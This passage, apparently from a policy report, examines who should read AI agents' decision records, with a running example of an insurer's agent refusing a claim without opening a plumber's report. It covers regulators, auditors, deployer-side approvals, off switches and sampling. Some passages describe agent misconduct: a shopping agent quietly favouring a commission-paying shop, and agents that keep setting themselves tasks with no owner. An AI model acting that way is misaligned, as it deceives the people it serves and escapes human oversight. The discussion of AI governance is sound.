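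Who reads an agent's record depends partly on who built the agent. If one company develops both the model and the agent, the AI Office supervises the agent and can inspect the company's premises and interview people there. If a software company builds an agent on somebody else's model, as in Petrov's case, national authorities supervise it. Two agents that do identical work could therefore have different readers with different powers. The division makes sense for the AI Office, which can investigate the model and the agent together. It is less helpful to a national authority, which would need the Commission's help to pursue an inquiry that leads back to the model. The software company, however, has a statutory right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider.

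### How data protection and securities regulators approach agents

The ICO opened a call for evidence about agents on 8 October 2026 and closed it on 20 November. It asked 45 questions, according to the National Law Review (2026). The ICO also set out what it currently expects, and its remarks on transparency address the difficulty of describing which data an agent uses. A lender with a fixed scoring system can describe once which data it uses, but an agent may draw on a device, internal systems, screenshots and outside tools. The sources and recipients of personal data can also change each time the workflow runs.

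Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO doubts a general explanation before the workflow starts is always enough. The ICO suggests that companies may need to add prompts, notifications and approval steps along the way, and accepts that these would cause some friction. Such steps would work for someone who asks an agent to book a holiday and watches the screen, but they wouldn't help Petrov, who isn't using the agent and doesn't know when it is running. For people in her position, the explanation has to come afterwards and describe the run that took place.

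The ICO's remarks on human involvement would help her more. The ICO expects companies to assess the whole workflow, and says human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions will not necessarily count as meaningful. A reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's limitations and weigh the factors it relied on. A British insurer would therefore find it hard to argue that a claims handler who approved a one-line summary had made the decision. The ICO also expects companies to be able to reconstruct what happened when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

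None of this is final. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, wrote on 24 November in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) that guidance would follow in spring 2027 and that the ICO would act against organisations that rush to market without considering privacy. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is also coming. The ICO can act before either is published because existing data protection law applies to agents, and the ICO has made enquiries with some of the leading AI companies.

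Securities regulators have approached agents through the firms that use them. Their international body, IOSCO, published its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) on 25 May 2026. The toolkit covers every type of AI system, including agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026). It is non-binding, so it doesn't give supervisors any powers they lack under national law.

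The toolkit is mostly a guide to what a supervisor should ask. According to the summary on Mondaq, supervisors should ask whether a system is so complex that staff could not diagnose the cause of an incident, and whether a person would notice and fix a problem before it did any harm. They should ask how many clients a problem would affect and whether the firm could compensate them. They should also ask whether the firm has the knowledge and resources to test and monitor what it uses.

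To judge human oversight, the toolkit distinguishes four arrangements:

- Human-in-control: the system only recommends, and a person decides whether to use the recommendation.
- Human-in-the-loop: the system acts only if a person approves.
- Human-on-the-loop: the system acts unless a person objects.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the system acts without anyone's involvement.

These labels are clearer than "meaningful human involvement", but a firm may choose one that overstates its human oversight. An agent that sends a trader sixty orders an hour for approval is formally in the second category, but if the trader approves every one, the approval probably adds little. A supervisor could discover this only by looking at records of the approvals. IOSCO recognises that human overseers tend to over-rely on AI, and it lists recordkeeping among the areas on which supervisors should focus. The Central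 Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) says that IOSCO will next review how firms handle governance, disclosure, recordkeeping and reporting.

The toolkit also gives a reason to have outside readers of any kind. If many firms buy from the same AI supplier, a single fault can spread across the market, and no firm would see it from its own records. The firm that assessed Petrov's kitchen might work for ten insurers. Each insurer would notice a few odd refusals, but only someone who could read all ten sets of packets would notice that large photographs kept going missing.

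### Workers' representatives

Trade unions have less power than regulators, but they often know better where to look. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system had reduced riders' access to shifts if they missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A rider who got fewer shifts in June could not have known that a strike in May was the reason, but a union could have compared the shifts of members who joined the strike with those of members who did not.

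The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires digital platforms to give detailed information about their automated systems to representatives of the people who work through the platforms, such as drivers, couriers and cleaners. A platform must tell them which systems it uses, what data and main parameters they take into account, how much weight each parameter has, and on what grounds it suspends accounts. It must do so before it introduces a system, before changes that affect working conditions, and whenever the representatives ask.

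Most people who receive a forty-page description of a ranking system can't do much with it. The directive addresses this by letting representatives choose an expert to help them when a platform consults them about a new system or a substantial change. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's expenses, provided they are proportionate. None of the other rules discussed here requires a company to pay for an expert to help non-specialist readers.

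At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how individual automated decisions have affected workers, involve the representatives, and send them the results. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which can mean changing the system or stopping its use. Representatives can't order any of this, and a platform that has consulted them may still do what it had planned. But they can support workers in court or before an authority. Where national law allows, they can also ask on a worker's behalf for a decision to be reviewed, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

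The directive has a gap in how it covers agents. It gives representatives information about systems and an evaluation of their effects, but no general right to the trace of each decision. The explanation of a suspension goes to the suspended worker, so a union that wanted to compare 300 suspensions would have to collect 300 explanations from its members, some of whom may have left the platform and be hard to reach.

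The directive also has to become national law before representatives can rely on it against a private platform. Only four member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026). *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (Europinione, 2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (444, 2026). In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft.

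The Commission can take late governments to court, and the court may fine them. Human Rights Watch suspects in *EU* (2026) that some are waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the directive as it did its rules on corporate sustainability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for these protections, so its reading of governments' motives deserves some caution, but employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive.

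The powers of all these readers differ more than the general phrase "outside oversight" suggests.

| Reader | What it may demand | Whom it may question | What it may impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation, training and test data, sometimes source code | Providers and deployers | Corrections, withdrawal from the market, fines |
| Fundamental-rights authority | Documentation; a technical test through the market surveillance authority | The organisations it supervises under its own law | Nothing under Article 77; whatever its own law allows |
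| European Commission | Documents, information, access for an evaluation | Providers of general-purpose models, and of agents built on their own models | Corrections, restrictions, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for model providers |
| ICO | Information, documents, access to premises | Organisations that control or process personal data | Orders to change or stop processing; fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
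| Securities supervisor | Whatever national law allows | The firms it supervises | Whatever national law allows |
| Workers' representatives | Details of automated systems, evaluation results, an expert | The platform | Nothing directly; they can complain or go to court |
| Auditor hired by the company | Whatever the contract allows | Staff whom the company makes available | Nothing |

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

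If a company can choose its auditor, set the questions and keep the report, the auditor's knowledge may not help anyone outside the company, even though the auditor may know far more about agents than a civil servant does. Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit schemes, including ones for children's products, financial statements and greenhouse gas emissions, and concluded that an audit on these terms may be no different in practice from one the company does itself.

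HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. ORCAA examined the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. HireVue handled the publicity, and anyone who wanted to read the audit had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A rejected candidate would have learned very little from the news that HireVue had passed.

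The best evidence on payment comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat, India. Auditors reported pollution more accurately when their fees came from a common pool than when the factories they inspected paid them. The trial also assigned auditors at random and had some of their readings checked, so payment was not the only change. Still, the result fits with research showing that car owners tend to choose lenient emissions inspectors and avoid garages that have failed their cars before.

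Several recent arrangements for overseeing AI companies would rely on private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. A yearly audit prevents a company from choosing a convenient time to be audited, but an agent can change a lot within a year. If the developer replaces the underlying model in March, the findings from February may describe a system no longer in use. For agents, it would make more sense to repeat the relevant tests after each substantial change.

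California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors. A register lets the public see who audits AI, and it could let the state exclude bad auditors. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration can already withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a supplier the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of food poisoning. Raji and colleagues found that auditors needed accreditation in every scheme they surveyed where the company chose and paid a third-party auditor. But a register alone would leave the company free to hire the most obliging auditor on it.

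The voluntary arrangements leave even more to the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company for months could see how an agent's instructions and permissions change from week to week, which an annual auditor would miss. But working so closely with a company can also make evaluators more lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before. Rotating evaluators would help, but each new one would need time to learn how the company's systems fit together.

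The White House accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump the same month, provides for an external auditor too. It is also voluntary, so a company can appoint and pay the auditor and decide who sees the findings, unless it agrees otherwise. The commitments would be worth much more if a regulator received the auditor's report at the same time as the company, and if the auditor could publish a summary over the company's objections.

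### Too few staff, and the company's own evidence

The most common objection to outside authorities is that they have too few staff. The Commission unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff just before its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A large insurer's agent might produce more packets in a day than a team of that size could read in a year. Raji and colleagues accept that the work requires far more scale and expertise than government agencies can currently offer.

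Defenders of outside reading can reply that nobody needs to read everything. In the example of the 5,000 claims, the agent had failed to open a document in 120 of the 1,320 refusals, or about 9%. If an official drew fifty refusals at random, the chance of missing every such case would be 0.91⁵⁰, which is less than 1%. One person could read fifty packets in a week. Software could count the failed tool calls in all 5,000, and the official could then concentrate on what those failures meant.

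This reply works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a thousand runs, the official would need about 3,000 packets. Rare faults can be the most serious, such as an agent occasionally paying a stranger. Complaints and incident reports are better than random samples for finding these faults, because the people who lost money have already found the cases. Partly for this reason, Raji and colleagues want a national system for reporting incidents. They would also let public interest groups, law firms and journalists, as well as academics, qualify as auditors.

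A harder problem than staffing is that an outside reader depends on the audited company for nearly all the evidence. One researcher examined how the accounting firm PwC monitored working conditions in factories and found that its audits had missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. With AI agents, a developer could select the evidence much earlier, when deciding what to log. In November 2026, three civil society organisations complained to EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties on AI companies rest on the companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

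Two measures would partly address this problem. A fine for false or incomplete information gives a company a reason to be honest, although the regulator has to discover the falsehood first. The auditor can also run its own tests instead of reading the company's results. NIST has companies submit their facial recognition models through a controlled interface and tests them without taking possession of the code. An authority could similarly give an insurer's agent a hundred invented claims, ten of them with unreadable attachments, and watch what it does. The authority would then not have to rely on the insurer's logs, provided that the agent it tested was the one that handled real claims.

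The authority could also use evidence that the company didn't produce. Petrov has a readable copy of the plumber's report and an email showing when she sent it. If the insurer's packets had listed only the documents the agent opened, nothing in them would have looked wrong. But an official who asked fifty claimants what they had submitted and compared their answers with the packets would still have found the missing reports.

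## The view that whoever deploys the agent should read it

An official who compares claimants' files with the insurer's packets will probably do so months after the refusals went out. The insurer could make the same comparison on the day it sends a refusal, because it holds both the packet and the email with Petrov's report attached. People who want the main reader to be the deployer, or the end user who works with the agent, think this speed matters more than an outsider's independence.

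### What the deployer can do with a record

Suppose the insurer changes its email system on a Monday and the agent can no longer open scanned reports. If the agent refuses about five claims a day, someone at the insurer who checks Monday's failed tool calls on Tuesday morning can stop it after five refusals, withdraw them before most of the letters arrive and have staff read the reports instead. A regulator that reviews figures every quarter would find the fault after about 300 refusals, and would then have to order the insurer to take the same steps.

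The deployer can also change what the agent may do. After reading Petrov's packet, the insurer could bar the agent from refusing any claim that has an unopened document. In the earlier example of 5,000 claims a year, the agent failed to open a document in 200, so staff would handle about four such claims a week. No claimant could make that change, and a regulator would need legal grounds to require it.

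IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes a trial in which this kind of reading was useful. An agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. The testers read its logged reasoning and found that it sometimes judged the details relevant or assumed it had to include everything it had received. This suggested that the agent needed more specific instructions, but IMDA does not report whether they solved the problem.

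### The argument from agency law

Deployers also have a claim to the record because the agent acts on their behalf. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, develop this idea from agency law, the rules for people who act for others, such as an employee who signs contracts for a company. Throughout the relationship, the principal, the person who gives the instructions, must be able to assess the agent's performance, give further instructions and withdraw the agent's authority. Without that assessment, the principal has little basis for new instructions or dismissal.

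An agent's authority covers what the principal asked for and whatever else the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that costs $150, when others charge $100 and $75. If the principal had set a limit of $120, the receipt would show that the assistant broke it, but with no limit set, the receipt doesn't settle whether the choice was within the assistant's authority. It helps to know that the assistant chose the most expensive courier because the principal called the document urgent and didn't mention price.

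The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Nobody can write instructions for every situation, so an agent has to fill the gaps, and the deployer often can't tell from the result how it did so. Petrov's insurer told its agent to refuse a claim if the policy excludes the cause of the damage. It probably didn't want the agent to decide the cause without reading all the evidence, but the refusal alone doesn't show that the agent did so.

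Companies can avoid some of these gaps by setting limits that software enforces. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that contributed a case to IMDA, runs a payroll agent. Each month its human resources director specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Enforcing a transfer cap requires no explanation from the agent, but explanations matter for the choices it makes within the limits.

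Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They don't claim that an AI agent is an agent in the legal sense. Software can't consent to the relationship, and fear of a lawsuit doesn't restrain it. Their argument is more modest as a result but easier to defend, since an insurer would want to know how its agent interpreted an instruction even if agency law didn't exist. They also doubt that an explanation should decide who is liable, because the stated reason may differ from what produced the action. A deployer can partly check this by rerunning the task several times with one detail changed. If the agent still picks the $150 courier after the deployer removes "urgent" from the instruction, urgency was probably not the reason.

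Under agency law, an agent must also put the principal's interests first. Desai and Riedl imagine a customer who asks a shopping agent for a record player under $450. One shop sells a model for $350 and another sells the same model for $300. The agent buys from the more expensive shop because that shop pays a commission to the company that runs the agent. The purchase is well within budget, so the customer sees no reason to complain. An honest explanation would reveal the commission, but the company controls the explanation.

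When a company deploys an agent that buys things for customers, the company and the customer have opposed interests, and each could claim to be the agent's principal. Desai and Riedl note that the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025 ranked the deploying company's instructions above the user's, so in legal terms such an agent would work for the company. A rule that the principal should read the record could then leave the customer without a record of her own purchase. It seems fairer to give customers the record whenever an agent spends their money, whoever wrote its instructions.

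Petrov is in an even weaker position, because agency law would treat her as a third party. The law protects third parties mainly by holding principals to the agreements their agents make, and that protection doesn't require anyone to show her a record.

### Explanations before, during and after a run

Most explanations come after an agent has acted, but Desai and Riedl suggest that companies also offer them before an agent does anything irreversible. If an assistant says it plans to spend $150 on a courier because a document is urgent, the user can set a limit of $100. A Washington Post reporter learned only from a credit card notification that OpenAI's Operator agent had spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including delivery and fees. But an agent that asked for approval of every purchase would save its user little effort, so deciding when it should ask remains a research problem.

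Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, propose three kinds of explanation for people who supervise agents:

- Action-process explanations set out what the system did or plans to do, in what order and why, and which agent carried out each step.
- Uncertainty explanations set out what the system assumed, which sources it relied on and where the result is most likely to be wrong.
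- Coordination explanations set out how several agents divided the work, whether they were independent and how they resolved disagreements.

Petrov's packet covers the agent's actions fairly well but has no field for uncertainty. The confidence of 0.58 appears only because the assessment firm's agent happened to return it. An explanation of how the agents coordinated might have helped the claims handler most. A handler who learns that a specialist damage-assessment agent also found a gradual leak may take this as confirmation. Jang and Sundar warn that people tend to trust a conclusion more when several agents agree on it or when one is labelled a specialist. As far as the packet shows, the insurer's agent had no other evidence of a leak and adopted the assessment agent's answer.

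Jang and Sundar also recommend showing the planned steps before the run if a mistake would be serious. Uncertainty may become apparent only during or after the run. They criticise ChatGPT's agent mode for displaying more steps than users can review. Users could pause the agent or take over the browser, but they couldn't give the agent new instructions during a run.

Jang and Sundar propose letting users choose which explanations they see and when, though they did not test this on users. The approach suits someone booking her own holiday. At an insurer, a hurried claims handler might turn off the uncertainty notices, so the employer should set a minimum that handlers always see.

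### Owners, approvals and the off switch

Some large companies don't know which agents they have. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists and surveyed 370 executives. Simple tools now let staff with no technical training build agents, and some companies have thousands of agents without comparable controls. The interviewees worried about agents that keep setting themselves new tasks indefinitely, with no clear owner to stop them. One, who works in healthcare, described how someone with permission to see patients' records can build an agent and share it with a colleague, who then gains access to those records through the agent.

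Nearly all the interviewees wanted to start with an inventory that lists each agent, its owner, where it runs and whether it is active. The inventory comes before any question about packets, because an agent whose creator has left the company may have no reader. In the survey, 76.1% of executives rated audit trails as critical or highly critical for trusting agents, and 80.2% gave the same rating to automatic safeguards that block forbidden actions. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have an interest in finding a need for it. The fears are credible, but neither the interviews nor the survey tested whether inventories or audit trails help anyone find mistakes.

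IMDA, which doesn't sell such software, recommends much the same starting point. Each agent should have its own identity, recorded in a central register and linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A link to a supervising agent is useful only if the chain ends with a person. As a rule, nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. That rule wouldn't have protected the patients' records, since the agent had no more access than its creator. IMDA's other advice, to limit each agent to the access its task requires and to make that access non-transferable, would have helped more.

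Ownership also has to cover different kinds of work. PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft internal reports, divides responsibility among four parties. The project owner is responsible for appropriate use and human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, a development team builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. The companies in IMDA's case studies contributed to them, so these accounts are better evidence of what companies intend than of what their staff do.

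IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do. It advises companies to require approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions, and when an agent behaves unusually. The request should make the risk clear without pages of logs. The person can approve or reject a simple action, but it may be better to let her edit a plan. For high-risk actions, a company can also demand written reasons. The MEP release gate checks the record automatically, whereas here a person considers the decision itself. In Petrov's case, a good request would have shown the handler that the agent hadn't opened the plumber's report.

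Tencent varies these demands in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent reads files freely but needs approval to change them, and that approval lasts only one session. It explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. Even after a developer has allowed a type of command, the agent can ask for approval again if a suspicious variation appears.

Approving can become a habit, so IMDA suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. A low override rate could mean that the approver is careless or that the agent is good. Response times are more informative, because someone who approves a refusal in four seconds can't have read the plumber's report first.

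The company also needs rules for alerts. IMDA suggests that minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may require halting the agent until a person has assessed the problem. If nobody can reach the responsible person, the system should deny the action by default. For the worst failures, the company should be able to shut the agent down and carry on by other means.

Each company still has to decide who may press the switch. A sensible rule would let any claims handler pause the agent but let only its owner restart it. An unnecessary pause delays some claims for an afternoon, but if a handler has to find a manager first, several more wrong refusals may go out. A sudden stop can also do harm, for example if the agent has cancelled a customer's old policy but not yet issued the new one. The rule should specify which steps the agent must finish or undo before it stops.

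### How many packets to read

Many runs will go ahead without anyone's approval, so companies check a sample afterwards. If a fraction p of runs is faulty and a reviewer reads the packets from n runs chosen at random, the chance that at least one run is faulty is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With one faulty run in 1,000 and a sample of 200, this is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. At fifty packets a week, the reviewer would spend four weeks reading a sample that most likely contained no faulty runs.

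If one run in 1,000 is faulty, one person would have to read about 3,000 packets to have a 95% chance of catching at least one faulty run (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999), even if she recognises every faulty run she reads. That would take her more than a year. If she misses half of them, she needs about 6,000 packets.

Risk-based sampling improves these odds by concentrating on runs that are more likely to be faulty or would do more harm. IMDA advises companies to prioritize high-risk activities such as financial transactions. Suppose an agent completes 20,000 runs, of which 20 are faulty. If 2,000 runs have a warning sign, such as a failed tool call or low confidence, and those include 16 of the faulty ones, a run with a warning sign is eight times as likely to be faulty as the average run.

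| How the reviewer picks 200 packets | Chance of including a faulty run |
|---|---|
| At random from all 20,000 | 18% |
| At random from the 2,000 with a warning sign | 80% |
| 150 with a warning sign and 50 without | 70% |

The improvement depends entirely on how many of the faulty runs carry warning signs. If only two of the 20 did, flagged runs would be no more likely than average to be faulty, and the chance would fall back to 18%. If none did, the reviewer could read all 2,000 flagged packets without finding a faulty run.

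Reserving fifty packets for runs without a warning sign lowers the chance from 80% to 70%, but it gives some protection against faults that nobody anticipated. Those fifty would rarely include one of the four faulty runs among the other 18,000, but if a software update began to spoil one unflagged run in twenty, they would have a 92% chance of including a spoiled run.

### When the deployer would rather not know

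The insurer chooses the warning signs, and it has a financial reason to choose badly. Refusing Petrov's claim saved it 8,400 euros, while paying a false claim would cost it money. An insurer that cared only about profit would review large payments closely and refusals hardly at all. Reading the packet could also be risky, because if Petrov sued, a packet that a manager had read and ignored would look worse than one nobody had opened. In Bovens's terms, the insurer would be both the actor that explains its conduct and the forum that judges it.

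Defenders of this view can reply that a company has a reason to look for its agent's mistakes if it has to pay for them. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and held the airline liable, but the airline had to pay only about 800 Canadian dollars.

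Liability is a weak incentive when few people sue. Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses ten claims of 8,400 euros and so saves 84,000 euros. Each claimant who sues and wins costs it 11,400 euros, made up of the claim and another 3,000 for the case. At least eight of the ten would have to sue and win before the refusals cost more than they saved. Courts or regulators could change this calculation by imposing penalties well above the unpaid claim. Liability works better for mistakes that already cost the company money, such as overpayments.

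Financial regulators also try to make senior people responsible for overseeing AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover AI agents at all financial institutions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. In the draft, MAS expected boards and senior management to oversee AI risks effectively, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The oversight requirements take effect in October 2027. The requirements for controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority of Singapore published AI risk management operationalisation handbook*. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risks.

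Britain's senior managers regime requires banks and insurers to record what each senior executive is responsible for. If the firm breaks the rules in an executive's area, regulators can penalise the executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An executive who never asked to see an agent's records would struggle to show that she had taken such steps, so the regime gives executives a reason to ask.

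In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", in a sentence quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) brings the same guidance to national banks.

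The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of agents under the general expectations for banking, and that the regulators plan to request information about banks' use of AI. Even for the models the guidance covers, regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). For now, a large bank has specific guidance on a conventional formula that scores loan applicants, but not on an agent that gathers their documents and applies the formula.

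Internal auditors can read what a department would prefer to ignore, because in a large insurer they normally report to a committee of the board, not to the head of claims, and can choose their own sample, including refusals. IMDA's advice that nobody should be able to delete the records of failed runs would help them. Separating the people who build an agent from those who monitor it would also help, though PwC Singapore's development team does not do this. But internal auditors still work for the insurer, which gains from wrongful refusals, so they offer more protection when a department hides faults from the company than when the company itself tolerates them.

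The EU's whistleblower directive protects employees from dismissal and other retaliation if they report breaches of EU law in areas such as data protection, consumer protection and financial services. They can report directly to an authority, and they are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, provided they had reasonable grounds. But an insurer can handle claims badly without breaking any of these laws, and a claims handler may not know whether it has broken one. A one-line summary of the refusal would also give her nothing to report.

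## The view that explanations are the wrong safeguard

Some people want claimants to read an agent's packets and others prefer officials or insurers, but they all expect the reading to do some good. Other scholars doubt that explanations protect anyone much. Most of them wrote about consumer paperwork, medical software or credit scoring, so it is not obvious which of their objections apply to agents.

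### Paperwork that nobody uses

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give people information to help them choose better, as lenders do with loan terms and websites with privacy policies. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the American law professors Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010) reviewed the evidence and concluded that such duties fail to inform people or improve their decisions. They blamed this partly on the politics of passing these laws and on companies' incentives in carrying them out, but mostly on how little people can do with the information. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

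One problem with explanations is their volume. The two professors' book follows an imaginary person who reads every disclosure that comes up in a day. Bubb recounts in *TMI* that this person has to pause the morning news to read the fine print in a commercial. Agents could make this worse. If they made thirty small decisions about someone each week and each explanation took two minutes to read, she would spend an hour a week reading, mostly about decisions that did her no harm.

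A borrower receives pages of terms about things that may never happen, whereas Petrov has just lost 8,400 euros and wants to know about one decision. The critique is therefore stronger against sending everyone a packet than against a right to ask for reasons after a refusal. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* also accuses the two professors of overreaching by ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

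In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) want lawmakers to decide which problems need regulation and then work out what would help, instead of mandating disclosure. This is good advice, though it leaves most of the work to the lawmaker. For insurance, a rule might forbid insurers to refuse a claim while a document remains unopened. Petrov would benefit from that rule without reading anything. But an official enforcing it would need to know which documents the agent had opened, and the trace is the obvious place to look.

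### Tested results instead of reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors should choose medical AI for its tested accuracy, even if nobody can explain its outputs. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out this argument before disputing it. London reasons that medicine often lacks a good theory of why its treatments work, so it would be odd to hold software to a higher standard. On his view, if a hospital chooses a less accurate system because its outputs can be explained, some patients will go undiagnosed.

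The history of medicine supports London's view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Meanwhile, a plausible theory led surgeons to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. He proposes that regulators approve an AI system for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for a specific illness. Developers would test it on varied data and compare it with existing practice in trials, and someone would recheck its accuracy after release.

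Agents are harder to test in advance than a program that reads scans. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible tool sequences, without counting the different results each tool might return. Testing each step separately can also mislead. If every step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, a twenty-step run succeeds only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

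Testing whole runs is better, provided that real cases resemble the test cases. If every test claim had readable attachments, the tests would not show what the agent used by Petrov's insurer does when it fails to open a document, which happened in 200 claims a year. A tester who thought to include unreadable files would have caught the fault before it harmed any claimant, but testers often learn what to include from records of earlier failures.

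London's objection is also to demanding reasons, and much of a trace doesn't give reasons. The entry "Plumber's report: error, unreadable file", for example, records an event. Someone who distrusts every reason an agent gives could still want that entry, because it shows that this run fell outside the test conditions.

Krishnan, another critic Buijsman discusses, argues that investigators can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes without any explanation. This works for comparing older and younger claimants, since the insurer knows their ages. But an investigator who wants to compare claims with and without an unopened document first has to know which claims had one.

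Buijsman himself replies to London that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people often make the final decision. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI system was right 86% of the time, but participants scored 55.5% without its help and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In a study of 181 recruiters, those given a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those given one with 75% accuracy, apparently because they made less effort.

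These results count against judging a system in isolation, but they don't show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman accepts that current explanations of AI outputs typically fall short of what their defenders want. London could also reply that a good trial would test the recruiter and the software together. Buijsman proposes keeping AI in supporting roles, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system's output. At Petrov's insurer, the agent might collect the documents and flag the unreadable one, and a handler would then decide. This would probably have saved her claim, but the insurer would have given up much of the time it hoped to save.

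Average accuracy is also little help to someone who has been wrongly refused. Suppose the agent decides 97% of 5,000 claims correctly and staff would get 94% right. The agent makes 150 mistakes where staff would make 300, which is a good reason to use it. But the 97% figure doesn't show whether refusing Petrov's claim was one of the 150 mistakes, and the insurer can't correct her case until someone finds out.

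Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to a general rule that AI must be explainable, but not to requiring explanations for serious decisions. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, whoever or whatever makes it, so an agent that sorts photographs needn't explain itself. His "catch" is that an explanation is useful only if we already know which considerations are acceptable. If we know that, we could write ordinary software that applies them.

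The catch seems too strong for agents, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. Nobody could write down every consideration that matters when reading a plumber's report, but anyone can see that an insurer shouldn't refuse a claim without reading the report.

### Seeing without power

Even a reader who spots the bad reason may be unable to do anything about it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that people who can see into a system can understand and govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, including that exposure doesn't change the conduct of a company with nothing to fear from it, and that a company can hide what matters by releasing too much. An insurer could answer Petrov with 400 pages of tool calls in which only one line mentions the unreadable file.

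Ananny and Crawford would examine a whole system, including its people and organisations, rather than the inner workings of one part. This suits agents well, because an engineer who understood every calculation in the insurer's language model would still not know that the assessment firm's agent had skipped two photographs, or that the insurer had set a threshold low enough for the refusal to pass.

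Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, apply a similar criticism to individual rights. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", which they compare to online consent, where people tick a box beneath terms they haven't read and the law treats them as having agreed. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation of an algorithm. Algorithms also often harm groups, while data protection law mainly gives rights to individuals.

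Petrov wouldn't need expertise to understand that the agent couldn't open her report. But she would need time to ask for the explanation, read it and write back, and a claimant who works two jobs or reads the language poorly may not manage that. If people have to request corrections individually, confident people will get more of them.

Edwards and Veale would make more use of other parts of the GDPR, such as certification schemes and the impact assessments that organisations carry out before risky processing. They also want regulators and civil society groups to review whole systems for accuracy and bias. These proposals would relieve claimants of the work of checking systems, but the reviewers would need evidence about what the system did. On this point Edwards and Veale are closer to those who defend outside authorities than to those who want to do without records.

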